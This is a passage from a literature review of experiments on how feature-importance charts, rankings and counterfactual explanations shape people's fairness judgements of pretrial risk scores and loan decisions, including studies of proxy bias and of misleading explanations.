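Input influence is the closest of the four explanations to a feature importance bar chart. It is a global explanation, so participants saw the same signs for every defendant whose prediction came from the same model.

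Participants generally considered predictions with case-based explanations less fair, while some other explanation styles could increase their confidence that the model was fair. The researchers also compared ratings for predictions that depended on the defendant's race with ratings for those that did not. These ratings differed less when participants saw input-influence explanations than when they saw the sensitivity-based statement that a different race would have changed the prediction (p = 0.02).

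An invented example shows why the plus and minus signs make it harder to see whether a prediction depended on race. Suppose a model predicts reoffending when a defendant's total score is above zero, and being Black adds 0.2. One Black defendant gets −0.1 from the other features, for a total of 0.1. Without the 0.2 for race, the prediction would flip. Another gets 0.9 from the other features, for a total of 1.1, so the prediction would be the same without the 0.2. The list of weights is the same for both defendants, so it can't show which prediction depended on race. The sensitivity-based explanation shows this directly, without the reader having to do the arithmetic.

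A local bar chart would probably have much the same problem. In a simple SHAP chart of this model, both defendants would have race bars of the same length, because race adds the same amount to both scores. A reader could tell the cases apart only by adding up all the bars and comparing the total with the cutoff, and the bars do not show the cutoff. Dodge and colleagues did not test such a chart, so this is a prediction.

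People could also disagree about which style served participants better. If fairness depends on whether race changed the outcome, the two defendants deserve different ratings, and the sensitivity-based explanation helps. But someone who objects to any use of race should rate both predictions as equally unfair, since the model added 0.2 to both scores. The list of weights would serve that person better because it shows that the model uses race. Dodge and colleagues concluded that problems with a whole model and problems with particular cases may call for different styles of explanation.

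Counterfactual explanations, which describe what might have been, also have critics. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to such explanations of a pretrial risk score, states the objection in its title.

### How prior views about race change the result

An explanation that reveals the influence of race should lower the fairness rating only if the reader thinks that influence is wrong. Dodge and colleagues therefore took participants' opinions about the use of race into account in their analysis. They found that people with different prior views reacted differently to the styles of explanation.

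Suppose two people read that a defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white. The first thinks race should never count and lowers her rating from 5 to 2. The second thinks race is a legitimate statistical predictor and leaves his rating at 5. The average drop is 1.5 points. Researchers who reported only this average could conclude that the explanation had a moderate effect on both people, when it had a large effect on the first and none on the second.

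The researchers varied the style of explanation, the training data, and whether race alone would flip the prediction. A three-way interaction between these factors would mean, for example, that the sensitivity-based style had a larger advantage in separating the two kinds of case for the model trained on the original records than for the model trained on the altered ones. This interaction was significant only when the analysis included participants' prior views about race.

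An innocent explanation for this is that accounting for people's existing views on race leaves less unexplained variation in their ratings, which makes a real effect easier to detect. But a result that depends on what else is in the analysis is less reliable, because researchers can usually choose among several sets of variables, and one of them may produce a significant result by luck. Detecting a three-way interaction also takes far more data than detecting a simple difference between groups, and 160 participants is not many. The finding is a good reason to measure prior views in later experiments, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its details.

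A more basic limitation of the study is that every participant saw some kind of explanation, so there are no ratings of unexplained predictions for comparison. Suppose two styles of explanation had average ratings of 4 and 5. Both made the prediction seem fairer if people would have rated it 3 without an explanation, but less fair if they would have rated it 6. The study can show that one style produced higher ratings than another, but not how fairness ratings would change if a court added an explanation to a score that previously had none.

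### An experiment with unexplained scores

Some later criminal justice studies measure decisions. One is *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a parole experiment with 48 participants. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* by Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) is the strongest later COMPAS experiment that includes both fairness ratings and an unexplained score. Its 559 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each estimated 30 Broward County defendants' risk of reoffending before trial.

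Different groups saw different information. One saw only the defendants' profiles, and another also saw a risk score from 0 to 10 with no explanation. Four more groups saw the score with one of these explanations:

- **A full SHAP list:** the features that raised the defendant's score and those that lowered it, each set in order of importance.
- **A short SHAP list:** only the most important feature in each direction.
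- **Varied counterfactuals:** three altered versions of the defendant that would have turned a high-risk prediction into a lower one, or the reverse. Any feature could change.
- **Selective counterfactuals:** the same, but only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge could change.

The SHAP lists contain some of the same information as a feature importance bar chart, but they have no bars to show how much more one feature mattered than another. Race and gender appeared in the profiles, as they would for a judge, but the model did not use them. Race could not appear in the lists as a reason for the score, and any racial bias in the model had to be indirect.

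At the end, participants rated the algorithm's fairness on a five-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues compared these ratings with how fair the scores had been for the 30 defendants each participant saw, measured by the gap between Black and white defendants' false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of defendants scored as high-risk among those who did not reoffend. For example, if four of eight Black defendants who did not reoffend had high scores, and two of six such white defendants did, the rates would be 50% and 33%, a gap of 17 percentage points. Because participants saw different defendants, the gap varied from one participant to another.

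If people can recognize this kind of unfairness, those who experienced a larger gap should give lower ratings. This happened only in the group with the full SHAP list. The relationship was not significant in the groups with unexplained scores or the short list, or in either counterfactual group. Taken at face value, this suggests that a complete list of the model's reasons helps people notice racial disparities, even when race is not on the list.

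One reason for caution is that Ibrahim and colleagues ran the test separately in five groups. Even if explanations made no difference and nobody could detect the gap, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. A significant result in one group and none in another also doesn't establish that the two groups differ, and the researchers report no direct comparison of the relationships. They also limited the analysis to the 72% of participants for whom the false positive rate was at least as high for Black defendants as for white ones, which would leave about 67 people per group if the groups were equal in size.

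The gap is a noisy measure because each false positive rate is based on few defendants. About half of the defendants in the data were Black and a third were white, so a typical participant would have seen around fifteen Black and ten white defendants. Only those who did not reoffend count towards the false positive rates. If six of the white defendants did not reoffend, one more high score among them would raise their rate by 17 percentage points.

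It is also unclear how participants could have detected the gap. As the researchers describe the task, participants were not told which defendants went on to reoffend, so they had no direct way to know which high scores were false positives. They may have noticed something related, such as that Black defendants tended to have higher scores or that the reasons in the lists seemed weak. If so, their ratings tracked the false positive gap only because it happened to coincide with what they noticed.

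Participants' comments show that people can misread the source of a disparity. One wrote that in some similar cases "the only difference was race", yet the risk factor was judged quite differently. The model did not use race, so two defendants with the same values for its six features would have received the same score. The participant may have been right to suspect a racial disparity, but at least one of those six features must also have differed.

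Other comments show prior views about algorithms in general, not just about particular features. One participant assumed the algorithm would include some "cultural and systemic racism" and therefore tended to lower its scores for Black defendants. Dodge and colleagues measured opinions about the use of race, but someone who expects every algorithm to be racist might call a model unfair whatever the explanation contained, even if the model left race out.

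The experiment has the comparison group that Dodge and colleagues lacked, so it could show whether adding an explanation raises or lowers fairness ratings on average. However, Ibrahim and colleagues do not report the average rating for each group. They relate individual ratings to the false positive gap and to how accountable participants thought they should be for their own decisions. The averages can't be inferred from these results, because a group could become better at recognizing the gap while its average rating rose, fell or stayed the same. The data are public in an online repository, *aamas23 factual counterfactual explanations*, which has a file on the individual participants and a summary of some of their survey answers. Someone could probably calculate the missing averages from these data.

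## Fairness ratings of credit decisions

Studies of loan decisions report some of the averages missing from the COMPAS experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Several asked people to rate the refusal of a loan, and compared those who were told how important each feature was with those who were not. These studies described importance in text, as a ranked list or with signs and numbers. Goyal and colleagues showed people bars, but asked mainly about gender bias. The text studies can therefore show whether knowing a feature's importance changes fairness ratings, but not what the bars add.

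### Adding a ranking to a list of features

The 2021 pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues and the larger study that Schoeffer and colleagues published in 2022 used nearly the same materials. Participants read that a finance company had refused someone a home loan. One applicant was an unmarried male graduate with a good credit history who earned $3,069 a month and wanted to borrow $71,000 over 480 months. Different groups received different amounts of information:

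1. Only the refusal, with no explanation (2022 study only).
2. The eleven features that the model used, with the applicant's value for each.
3. The same list, plus a ranking of the features from most to least important.
4. The list and the ranking, plus three counterfactuals, each describing one change that would have led to an approval.

A single line of text ranked the features from most to least important, in the order credit history, loan amount, the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, property area, marital status, dependants, education, length of the loan, self-employment and gender. The researchers produced this global ranking using permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The ranking gave no weights and did not show whether a feature had helped or hurt the person.

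The second and third groups differed only in whether they saw the importance ranking, so comparing them isolates its effect. The table gives the average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The pilot had 58 participants and the 2022 study had 397. Each participant rated two refusals.

| Information | Procedural fairness, 2021 | Informational fairness, 2021 | Informational fairness, 2022 | Trustworthiness, 2022 |
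|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | – | – | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Features | 3.28 | 2.79 | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Features and ranking | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Features, ranking and counterfactuals | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.68 | 3.51 |

In the 2022 study, the ranking raised ratings of informational fairness by 0.37 points, a statistically significant difference. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Here d is about 0.3 using the standard deviation of single answers, and closer to 0.5 using the smaller standard deviation of people's average scores. Adding counterfactuals raised the ratings by about the same amount again.

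Trustworthiness ratings rose by 0.33 points when the ranking was added, but the increase was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The two increases are almost the same size, so the results don't show that a ranking informs people without affecting their trust.

Only the pilot asked about procedural fairness, with statements such as "Those procedures are free of bias". The ranking raised these ratings by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 19 people. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.4 to +0.6, so the ranking could have made the process seem noticeably less or more fair. A study would need about 700 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of 0.12.

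Participants who also saw counterfactuals rated the process 0.63 points fairer than those who saw only the features. The difference was significant, but only marginally once the researchers controlled for participants' gender. Schoeffer and colleagues urged great caution about all the pilot's numbers.

In the 2022 study's first comparison, people who saw only the refusal did not learn that a computer had made the decision, while everyone else did. The small difference between 2.71 and 2.93 could therefore come from the list of features, from learning that the decision was automated, or from both.

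### What people still wanted to know

Schoeffer and colleagues also asked people what information they lacked if they could not judge whether the process was fair. Among those who saw only the refusal, 21% seemed satisfied with the information they had. This rose to 54% with the list of features, 63% with the ranking and 78% with the counterfactuals. The researchers counted anyone who skipped the question as satisfied, which probably makes all these figures too high.

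By this measure, the list of features made by far the largest difference, although it had barely changed the informational fairness rating. Learning which features the company used seems to have answered one question for people but raised others. People who saw the list asked why the company considered these features and not others, how much each one counted, and whether it counted for or against the applicant.

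The ranking did not show whether each feature helped or hurt the applicant. One participant complained of not knowing whether being married was "a good or bad thing" for the applicant. A local bar chart would show both the direction and the size of each effect, so it might raise informational fairness more than the ranking did. It could also provoke more objections, because a reader who sees a bar for being unmarried pointing towards refusal has something more specific to object to than a reader who sees only that marital status ranked sixth.

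The refused graduate's case shows another weakness of a global ranking. Credit history ranks first, but his was good, so it probably wasn't why he was refused. Loan length ranks ninth, yet the company would have approved him if he had asked for 408 months instead of 480. A participant who saw a similar mismatch found it odd that a feature the applicant could change to get the loan ranked so low. Both explanations can be correct, because the ranking describes the model's performance over many applicants and the counterfactual describes one applicant. A local chart should fit his case better.

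### Gender in last place

Many participants objected to the features themselves. Of the comments about inappropriate features in the 2022 study, 72% were about features that participants considered irrelevant to whether a person would repay, and 28% were about features they considered morally wrong to use, mainly gender, education and marital status. Some participants assumed that if gender was on the list, the company must be using it against women.

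The ranking reassured many participants because gender came last. One thought gender could "play a part in the decision making, but not a big one". A ranking or chart helps someone with this view see whether the model gives gender too much weight. Others do not accept any use of such attributes. In 14% of the comments about the ranking, people still objected to the inclusion of gender or marital status.

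These reactions suggest that the effect of showing importance depends on what the explanation reveals. Neither study tested this, because gender always came last.

People may also have been too reassured by seeing gender ranked last. A ranking without weights doesn't show whether the last feature hardly matters or matters nearly as much as the one above it. Marital status, income and a co-applicant's income all ranked higher than gender, and any of them could act as a proxy for it. Schoeffer and colleagues checked informally for obvious problems in the model's output but, as in the pilot, did not report whether the model treated men and women equally.

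### Numbers with plus and minus signs

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for either a house or a holiday. Everyone saw the ten pieces of information the bank had requested. Half also saw an explanation with three counterfactuals and a ranked list of features, each with a number beside it. A negative number meant the feature had contributed to the refusal.

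The list began with Kim's credit score (−0.15), the amount requested (−0.12) and annual income (−0.09). A local bar chart would show the same numbers, but the list followed the order of the bank's general criteria rather than the size of the numbers. The number of dependants was ninth in the list, although it had the fourth-largest effect on Kim (−0.07). A reader has to compare the numbers in the list to notice this, whereas the length of the bar would stand out anywhere in a chart.

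The explanation raised ratings of informational fairness. It accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings that the study's other experimental factors didn't explain, equivalent to a difference of about one standard deviation between the groups. The effect was similar for the house and the holiday. A further analysis suggested that it was largest among people who knew little about AI.

The design can't show how much of this came from the numbers, because everyone who saw them also saw the counterfactuals. In the 2022 study by Schoeffer and colleagues, the ranking produced about half of the combined gain from a ranking and counterfactuals, but the split could easily be different when the ranking has numbers.

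The explanation had a more limited effect on procedural fairness. People who saw it rated the bank's process as more consistent, perhaps because they could see that the bank applied standard criteria to every customer. Yurrita and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

They also asked for a single rating of overall fairness and examined which of the other ratings predicted it. Each additional point for procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points for overall fairness, compared with only 0.27 for informational fairness. The same people gave all the ratings at the same time, so these associations don't show that one rating influenced another. But if they reflect how people form an overall judgement, an explanation that only makes people feel informed will change that judgement only modestly.

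The researchers left gender and marital status out of the information Kim's bank asked for because both are legally protected characteristics. Participants generally considered the remaining features fair and relevant. Reactions were more critical in a preliminary study with 58 other people, where the list included gender. When asked what they would want to contest about a refusal, 28 of them mentioned the features or their weights, and one called the use of gender discriminatory.

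The preliminary study also compared ways of describing importance. Each participant saw five explanations of the same refusal and chose the two that were easiest to understand. A plain ranking got 24% of these votes and a list with signed numbers got 17%. When participants chose the explanations that would best help someone contest the decision, the numbers got 21% and the ranking got 18%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the simplest display isn't always the most useful for someone who wants to object. The most popular explanation overall, chosen by 25 of the 58 participants, combined signed numbers with counterfactuals.

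*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) is a newer study with a design that would isolate the effect of showing feature contributions more cleanly. One group of participants sees an AI's prediction about a loan applicant, with its confidence and accuracy, and another group also sees the Shapley contribution of each feature. Participants act as the lender and accept or reject eight applications, after eight for practice. These decisions don't measure perceived fairness, because someone can dislike how a model works and still agree that the applicant is a bad risk. Adding a few questions about fairness would provide the missing comparison between SHAP values and an unexplained prediction.

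### Four refusals side by side

How people encounter an explanation may matter as much as its content. Dodge and colleagues took their four styles of explanation from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, which tested the styles in two ways. All the explanations in that study were text, even in the input-influence style, which used plus and minus signs.

In the first online experiment, 325 people were divided equally among the four styles and a group with no explanation. Each person rated 12 decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, and always saw the same style. The style generally made little difference. For loans, it had a significant effect on whether people thought the process was fair (p = 0.046), but with several scenarios and questions to test, a result this close to the threshold could easily arise by chance.

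In the second experiment, 65 people saw the same applicant refused by four lenders, each of which explained its decision in a different style. A similar task covered insurers. This time, the style affected whether people thought the lending process was fair (p < 0.001) and whether they thought the applicant deserved the refusal (p = 0.0001). Case-based explanations, which described a similar past customer, received the lowest ratings.

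Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style get used to it and start to pay more attention to the applicants. Every style also showed the same features, so people with firm views about those features might give similar ratings whatever the style. Alternatively, seeing four explanations of the same refusal may have made it obvious what the researchers were comparing, and participants may have treated the explanations differently because they thought they were expected to.

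The first experiment is more realistic for someone who applies to one bank and sees one explanation, and it suggests that the explanation's style won't matter much. The second is more realistic for someone who shops around and may compare several. A researcher who shows people a bar chart beside a text explanation will therefore probably find a larger difference in fairness ratings than a bank would after replacing one with the other.

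Neither experiment establishes whether input influence was better than no explanation. The reported statistical tests have three degrees of freedom, as a comparison of four groups would. The first experiment had five groups, so the tests appear to compare the four explanation styles and leave out the people who saw no explanation.

In interviews with 19 other people, the signs sometimes led participants to question whether a feature's weight was proportionate. One participant agreed that a loan applicant's existing debts were relevant but thought "minus 7" was excessive. A plain list of features can't prompt this objection, because it doesn't show how much the debts counted.

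### Better informed about the same model

In the 2022 study by Schoeffer and colleagues, the model was the same for all four groups. Ratings of informational fairness rose from 2.71 to 3.68 as people received more information, but the company treated its applicants no better. Participants rated statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made", and those with more information had good reason to agree. The company would be wrong to present the higher score as evidence that its model was fair.

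In the pilot, people who found the explanation easy to understand also tended to rate informational fairness highly (a correlation of 0.69), but the link with procedural fairness was weak and not significant (0.23). This suggests that people distinguish between the two to some extent. One person Binns and colleagues interviewed drew the same distinction, calling a decision "not fair at all really" but understandable from the company's point of view.

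Trust may be where the distinction breaks down. Schoeffer and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which additional information affected trust in two ways. Each step up in information raised informational fairness by 0.37 points, and each of those points raised trust by 0.78:

indirect effect = 0.37 × 0.78 ≈ 0.29

total effect = 0.29 − 0.09 = 0.20

The −0.09 is the direct effect of more information on trust among people who felt equally well informed. The researchers suspect that learning about features such as gender made some people trust the system less, but feeling informed more than made up for it. The calculation assumes that feeling informed leads to trust. If people who already trust a system also rate its explanations more highly, the indirect effect, through feeling informed, is smaller than estimated.

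Even ratings of the explanation itself can depend on whether people think it came from a computer or a person. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) gave 196 people the same features, ranking and counterfactuals. They told half of them that a computer had made the decision and provided the explanation, and the other half that a person had. Informational fairness was rated 3.68 on average for the computer and 3.47 for the person, a significant difference. Participants' comments suggested that they saw computers as free of emotion and subjective judgement. One of the people who read about Kim went further and wrote that the decision could not be biased "because it's AI".

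Ratings of the process can also rise without any change to the model. Readers who learned that Kim could appeal rated procedural fairness clearly higher than those who learned that Kim could not. This is reasonable, because an appeal is part of a fair process. But the model refused Kim for the same reasons in both cases, so a lender could raise its procedural fairness rating by adding an appeals form while leaving a biased model in place.

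If a model is fair and people begin by suspecting it, an explanation that raises their fairness ratings makes those ratings more accurate. To tell whether an explanation has misled people, researchers need to know how fair the model is and preferably to test an unfair one as well. Schoeffer and colleagues propose comparing a trustworthy system with an untrustworthy one. For the untrustworthy system, more explanation should ideally raise informational fairness and lower trust. If trust rose for both systems, the explanations would be creating unwarranted trust.

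### Refused and granted loans

All of these rating experiments described refusals, partly because people are more likely to want an explanation when they don't get the loan. The experiments therefore can't show how approval would change the ratings, or whether an explanation would matter less to someone who got the loan.

Yurrita and colleagues discuss outcome favourability bias, in which people's fairness ratings depend on whether the decision benefits them. They tried to limit it by telling participants a story about Kim instead of asking them to imagine their own refusal. They acknowledge that people who had been refused themselves might have reacted differently. Real applicants who are turned down would probably judge the decision more harshly than the participants in these experiments, who rate decisions about someone else.

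The outcome also affects what an explanation contains. The invented lender's model favours men, and its cutoff refuses a woman but approves a man with the same income. The bar for sex is −0.05 in her SHAP chart and +0.05 in his. Both charts show the same direct bias, but it appears as a reason for refusal in hers and a small advantage in his. If she rates the model as less fair than he does, the cause could be the outcome, the direction of the bar, or both.

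To separate these effects, an experiment would need four groups: approved and refused applicants, each with and without a chart. Researchers can't assign outcomes at random, because the model determines them, but they could choose pairs of applicants with almost identical profiles and charts, one just above the cutoff and one just below.

*Trust in Transparency* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants enter an age, a sex, an income and a loan amount, and a system approves or rejects the request. Sometimes the system shows feature importance or one of two other kinds of explanation, and sometimes it gives none. People can try different inputs, so someone who changed only the applicant's sex and got a different decision would discover direct bias without an explanation. But letting people choose the inputs makes the effect of an approval harder to measure. People who enter high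 incomes will probably be approved more often than people who enter low ones, and the two groups may differ in other ways too.

### What bank staff look for

Loan officers judge applications for a living, so they may find different explanations useful than online participants do. For *Towards Responsible AI* (2022), Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues held workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from an Italian bank before designing FairHIL, a tool for investigating whether lending models are fair. The staff examined 1,000 real, anonymized applications with 26 features.

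Both groups thought it unfair for AI to use gender or citizenship. Age was more contentious. The loan officers pointed out that young people often have no credit history and that a long loan to an older person can be too risky. They could therefore see a bar for age in the chart as reflecting a legitimate concern about repayment in one case and discrimination in another.

The loan officers cared most about whether similar applicants received similar treatment, and they repeatedly brought up whether a person could afford the loan. One asked why someone who could afford a loan should get a different decision for a car than for healthcare. The data scientists preferred statistical measures that compare groups. A local bar chart explains the prediction for one applicant, so it suits the loan officers' approach better, but they would still need a second chart to see how the model had treated a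 similar person.

The workshops did not test importance charts, but the staff's reactions to other displays are relevant. Nakao and colleagues showed them Sankey diagrams, which use bands of different widths to connect the values of one feature to those of another. Both groups wanted to see such relationships but found the diagrams too complex, and asked for simpler pictures or plain numbers. They responded better to a causal graph, in which arrows between features show which ones affect others. One data scientist used it to trace how gender affected the bank's decision through the applicant's credit risk level, and said the next step was to ask whether that effect was acceptable. An importance chart for the same model might show only a long bar for credit risk, and not gender's effect on it.

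The staff also wanted to know what proportion of each group the bank had accepted, which is needed to check demographic parity. They did not judge fairness from these numbers alone. One loan officer noticed that the bank rejected foreign applicants more often and compared the rates to see how large the gap was. Another thought a higher approval rate for Italians was "nothing unusual", because they usually earn more.

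## What people infer about sex and race from the bars

The Italian bank staff wanted to compare acceptance rates between groups, but local bar charts don't show those rates. Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment is the most direct test of whether people can infer from the bars that a model treats men and women differently.

### Two biased models and six groups

Participants answered a survey about the AI after each of the two rounds of loan profiles, and learned of the model's bias in between. The table shows how the six groups differed.

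| Feature in the profiles | Bars | What participants learned between rounds | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Bias | 51 |
| University | No | Bias | 45 |
| University | No | Bias and the link between university and gender | 48 |
| Gender | Yes | Bias | 68 |
| University | Yes | Bias | 69 |
| University | Yes | Bias and the link between university and gender | 69 |

In the bias disclosure, participants read the model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women in the first round and learned that the model had failed the 80% test for adverse impact. The correlation disclosure was a figure showing how strongly each university was associated with women or men in the training data. The university groups that did not see this figure still read a general warning about proxies, with zip codes and race as the example, so they had a hint.

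The models were simple enough for the researchers to draw the bars directly from the models' weights, without LIME or SHAP. The red bar for a women's college therefore showed that the model counted it against the applicant. However, the charts covered only the six features in the profile, and the models used nine others.

University was a strong proxy for gender. The correlation between attending a particular women's college and being a woman was at least 0.27, while no other numerical feature had a correlation with gender above 0.014. Real credit records are more likely to contain many weak proxies, which would be harder to spot.

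### Noticing the bias and following it

The next table shows how first-round answers, given before any disclosure, differed between people who saw bars and people who did not. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Goyal and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0175 instead of the usual 0.05 because they ran many tests.

| Effect of adding bars | Gender model | University model |
|---|---|---|
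| Agreement that the AI was fair across genders (1–5) | −0.89* | +0.11 |
| Gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI | +33 points* | −3 points |
| Share of women judged likely to repay on time | −13 points* | −7 points* |
| Share of men judged likely to repay on time | −4 points | 0 points |
| Parity ratio | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Accuracy | +4 points* | +2 points* |
| False negatives (judged late, would have repaid on time) | +7 points* | +3 points |
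| False positives (judged on time, would have been late) | −10 points* | −4 points |

The bars exposed direct bias. When the profiles listed gender, people who saw the bars rated the model 0.89 points less fair, a large effect (Cohen's d of roughly 0.95). When the profiles listed university instead, the bars did not significantly change the rating. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.28, which means any added suspicion of the university model was tiny.

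But when deciding who was likely to repay, people who saw bars chose fewer women, with both models. Each participant saw five women, so the 13-point drop with one model means about two fewer favourable judgements for every three participants. With the university model, there was about one fewer for every three. Participants' decisions were still fairer on average than those of the model alone, but the bars made this improvement smaller.

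People who were better at recognizing gender bias also followed it more. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the bars helped participants rationalize the unfair predictions, and participants' written reasons fit this explanation. Without bars, people relied on their own impressions of a university, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". With bars, some adopted the model's assessment. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", and another called a mixed college good because it was "listed as a good one". The bars also made the university model seem more predictable, by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, so people may have felt that they understood the model while missing what was wrong with it.

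The figures may also overstate how many people agreed with the AI, because the researchers counted "Neutral" answers as agreement. Before the disclosure, many people who saw the bars wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to choose "Complete" or "Neutral". If the AI had predicted that she would be late, a "Neutral" answer counted as a judgement that she would be. Some of the drop in favourable judgements may therefore come from people who doubted the prediction but did not overrule it.

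The gain in accuracy is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers' estimates of who would repay included the link they had created between gender and repayment. By their calculation, if an applicant's other details don't help predict repayment, a woman has a 40% chance of repaying on time and a man has a 60% chance. Someone who marks women down will therefore tend to score as more accurate. The bias is unfair by the standard of demographic parity, but the predictions about women were not simply errors.

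People who trusted AI more at the start gave the university model significantly higher fairness ratings. Goyal and colleagues found no significant relationship for the gender model and concluded that trusting people are specifically worse at noticing indirect bias. But the estimated effects were similar (1.54 for the university model and 1.31 for the gender model), and the gender comparison included about half as many people. General trust in AI may make people less critical of both kinds of bias.

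### Telling people about the bias

The disclosures helped most among people who were shown the bars and the university model. The table shows how answers changed between the first and second rounds.

| Model | Bars | Disclosure | Fairness rating | Women judged likely to repay | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | No | Bias | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| University | No | Bias | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
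| University | No | Bias and link | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
| Gender | Yes | Bias | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| University | Yes | Bias | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| University | Yes | Bias and link | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

For people who saw no bars, learning only about the bias had no significant effect. Also telling them about the link between university and gender lowered their fairness rating of the university model by 0.42 points but did not significantly change the parity of their decisions. They knew that the model penalized women's colleges in general but could not see how much this had affected a particular applicant.

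People who were shown the bars could see the negative weight on women's colleges, and several objected to it. Once they knew about both the bias and the link between college and sex, their fairness rating fell by 0.66 points and their parity ratio rose by 0.16. But others had trouble remembering which colleges were for women, and many who recognized the bias still answered "Neutral" or agreed that a woman would repay late. One participant, in a group that knew only about the bias, was concerned about discrimination but did not know "how to discern that from these charts".

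Among participants who saw the bars, the disclosure hardly changed fairness ratings of the gender model, probably because the bars had already shown them the bias. But it led them to judge more women likely to repay. Even an explicit statement of bias did not sway some participants, one of whom wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

A lender deciding whether to introduce bars needs to compare people who had neither bars nor disclosures with people who had both. Those who had both rated the gender model 1.01 points less fair. They rated the university model 0.27 points less fair if they knew only about the bias and 0.46 points less fair if they also knew about the link. But the changes in the parity ratio ranged from −0.03 to +0.03, and none was significant. The disclosures roughly cancelled the harm the bars had done to people's decisions, and the net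 benefit was that more people recognized the bias.

Some of these changes may have come from the first survey, which asked which features might have led to gender bias and listed university among the options. Every group received a disclosure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the survey from the effect of the disclosure.

Disclosures about criminal-risk scores have had weaker effects. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but only with warnings about the tool's "limitations and cautions", ProPublica reported. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested such warnings on 878 people in the United States who had served on juries. Participants considered 50 past cases and saw no feature importance bars. The warnings changed their confidence and their estimates of the risk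 of reoffending, but not their decisions about bail. Simplifying the wording or adding that the predictions were not very accurate made little difference. These warnings were general, however, whereas the loan participants learned the size of a specific disparity.

The timing of information about bias may matter too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the parole experiment with 48 participants, displayed the AI's supposed ethnic bias beside each recommendation. People decided more fairly with this display than on their own, but only marginally more fairly than with the same kind of recommendations and no display. The amounts of bias were randomly generated, so the experiment tested how people react to a disclosure of bias, not to the workings of a biased model.

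### When there is no bar for sex or race

A chart without a bar for sex or race can lead a reader to conclude that neither affects the prediction. That conclusion can be wrong even if the chart is accurate. For example, when the invented lender removed sex from its model, the sex bar disappeared but part of the gap between men and women remained.

The results for the university model show that people can miss an indirect bias. The bars did not significantly raise the fairness rating, so the results don't show that people took the lack of a gender bar as evidence of fairness. To test whether they do, researchers could show all participants the same university bars and tell only some of them that the model had no access to gender.

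A study of bail predictions gives stronger evidence that people are reassured when protected attributes are missing. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model of if-then rules that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. They showed 41 law students either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

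| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The real rules, including race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four features | 70% |
| An explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

The model was the same in every case, and each explanation matched at least 97% of its predictions. The students' comments also suggest that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared. But each version had only about ten readers, so one person's answer could change a percentage by about ten points. The students rated their trust in the model rather than its fairness, and they saw rules rather than bar charts. Most importantly, the model used race and gender directly, and the researchers designed two of the explanations to hide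 this. An accurate bar chart would have shown both features. The study therefore shows how people react when an attribute is missing from an explanation, but not whether they can recognize a proxy for it.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) offers a formal way to find some of the cases that readers miss. An explanation is a "factor of proxy discrimination" if it leaves out the protected attribute but everyone it applies to has the same value of that attribute. Suppose a lender refuses applicants from one college who want more than $4,000. That explanation doesn't mention sex, but it meets the definition if every applicant it applies to is a woman. A reader can't check this from one person's chart, because it requires knowing who else the explanation covers. The definition is also strict, so an explanation that applied to 99 women and one man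 would not qualify.

Criminal records probably contain many proxies for race. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) found that the other features in its reoffending data predicted race fairly well, and that adding race did not make predictions of reoffending much more accurate. If the chart for a reoffending model has no bar for race, that is therefore weak evidence that the model's predictions are unrelated to race. But the other features did not contain all the information about race, and a model that could infer race from them does not necessarily do so.

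There appears to be no published experiment in which people saw feature importance bars for a reoffending model that used a proxy for race and then judged whether the model was racially biased. The COMPAS experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes close because its SHAP lists did not include race, but it did not compare models with and without a known proxy, and participants were not told which features were linked to race.

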